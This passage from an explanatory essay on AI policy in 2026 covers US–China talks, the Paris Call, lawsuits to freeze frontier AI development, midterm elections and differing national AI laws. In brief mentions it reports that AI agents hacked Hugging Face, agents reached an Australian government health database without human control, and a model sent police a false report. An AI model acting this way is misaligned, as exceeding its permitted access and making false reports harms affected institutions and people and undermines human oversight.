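Specific incidents appear to have influenced American officials more than talk of extinction has. In April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting because of what Mythos could do. In July, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited the hack as a reason, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill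 Switch' On Risky Systems*. Earlier warnings may still have had an effect by helping officials see the incidents as signs of something worse.

### Do legislators neglect present harms?

Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues say that bills such as SB 1047 steer American policy towards speculative threats and away from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi found that ordinary readers were not distracted in this way, but institutions still could be.

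Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. That is a reasonable criticism of the papers, but evidence that legislators neglect present harms would have to come from studying what legislators do.

California did not neglect AI's present harms while it debated catastrophic ones. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, Governor Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including measures on deepfakes, watermarks and the protection of children and workers. The US Senate subcommittee that discussed superhuman AI also held one of its six hearings on journalism and another on election deepfakes. In 2024, when extinction was already a familiar topic, Colorado passed an AI law on discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

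These examples show that legislators can work on both present harms and catastrophic risks, but they might have done more about present harms without the talk of catastrophe. Agencies also decide what to enforce after a bill passes, so a better test would compare how they divided their staff and budgets before and after they took on catastrophic risks.

Leach blames optimism for legislators' neglect of AI's present harms, arguing that when senators accept that AI may cure cancer, those harms seem worth tolerating. If critics of optimism and critics of doom both find that legislators overlook present harms, the cause may have little to do with either story. For example, the people who suffer those harms may have little political influence.

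### Talks, declarations and lawsuits

Several events in the autumn of 2026 made slower AI development look more possible than it had in January. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, ranked international agreements by how hard they would be to reach with authoritarian governments. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models to a common standard before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

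The United States and China have not publicly reached even the first of these. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

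Such talks can still matter. A working incident channel might prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and each government may trust a little more that the other would hold back. But either government can withdraw without breaking any obligation.

Al Jazeera reported that the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. He cannot impose one. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves them to decide when that is. According to The Next Web, the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

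On 12 November four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. In their complaint, the nonprofits challenge the inevitability claim, arguing that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (quoted in Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also use the executives' own warnings, which critics had dismissed as a sales pitch, as evidence against the companies, so those warnings now carry a legal risk.

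Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They object to five practices, including developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including one in which agents gained access to an Australian government health care database and another in which a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

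The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. A judge could also find that the companies broke the law in particular cases but still refuse to halt a whole field of research. California's attorney general brought a narrower case against OpenAI three days later. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In that case, a court could order better safeguards without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence.

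In a lawsuit in September, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competition law is therefore one of the pressures that make a slowdown difficult, but Congress could remove that pressure by exempting agreements on safety.

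Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. An analysis in the newsletter Transformer found that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those funded by the AI industry did badly. It considered strong legislation now much more likely. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

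| Event | Legal force in early December 2026 | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and Shenzhen talks | None | A written agreement, with some way to check compliance |
| Guterres's call for a global framework | None | A treaty that countries ratify |
| Paris Call | None | National laws or enforceable contracts |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | None on the development of AI | A court order against the companies |
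| California's lawsuit | None on OpenAI's safeguards | A court order or a settlement |
| Midterm elections | New members of Congress, but no new AI law | A bill that Trump signs, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto |

This weakens the argument that governments cannot slow AI because rivals will never discuss restraint and voters will never reward it, though it doesn't show that governments will slow AI.

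### The same technology under different rules

Countries with access to similar AI have ended up with different laws, so the technology does not determine how societies respond to it. The United States has no general federal law on AI. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as using software to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment for public chatbots that can influence opinion. The chatbots' answers must also respect "core socialist values".

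Law can also change how a single company behaves. Leach notes that when Meta used people's data to train its Llama models in 2024, it let them opt out only if they lived in the European Union, where privacy law protected them. The company and its technology were the same inside and outside the EU, so the difference came from the law.

This is good evidence against hard determinism about the effects of AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone can prevent superintelligence. A determinist can reply that AI kept advancing throughout. American companies released more capable models every few months, Chinese companies followed some months behind, and Europe's rules mainly affected what people could buy and use in Europe. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Supporters of a delay had argued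 that the rules would hold European companies back, which is the kind of competitive pressure that soft determinists describe. But the same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, so not every change loosened the rules.

But none of these laws limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it. American, European and Chinese officials have also promoted their own AI industries while regulating them. The determinist's reply has the same weakness as the forecasts discussed earlier, because it relies on progress that governments were encouraging.
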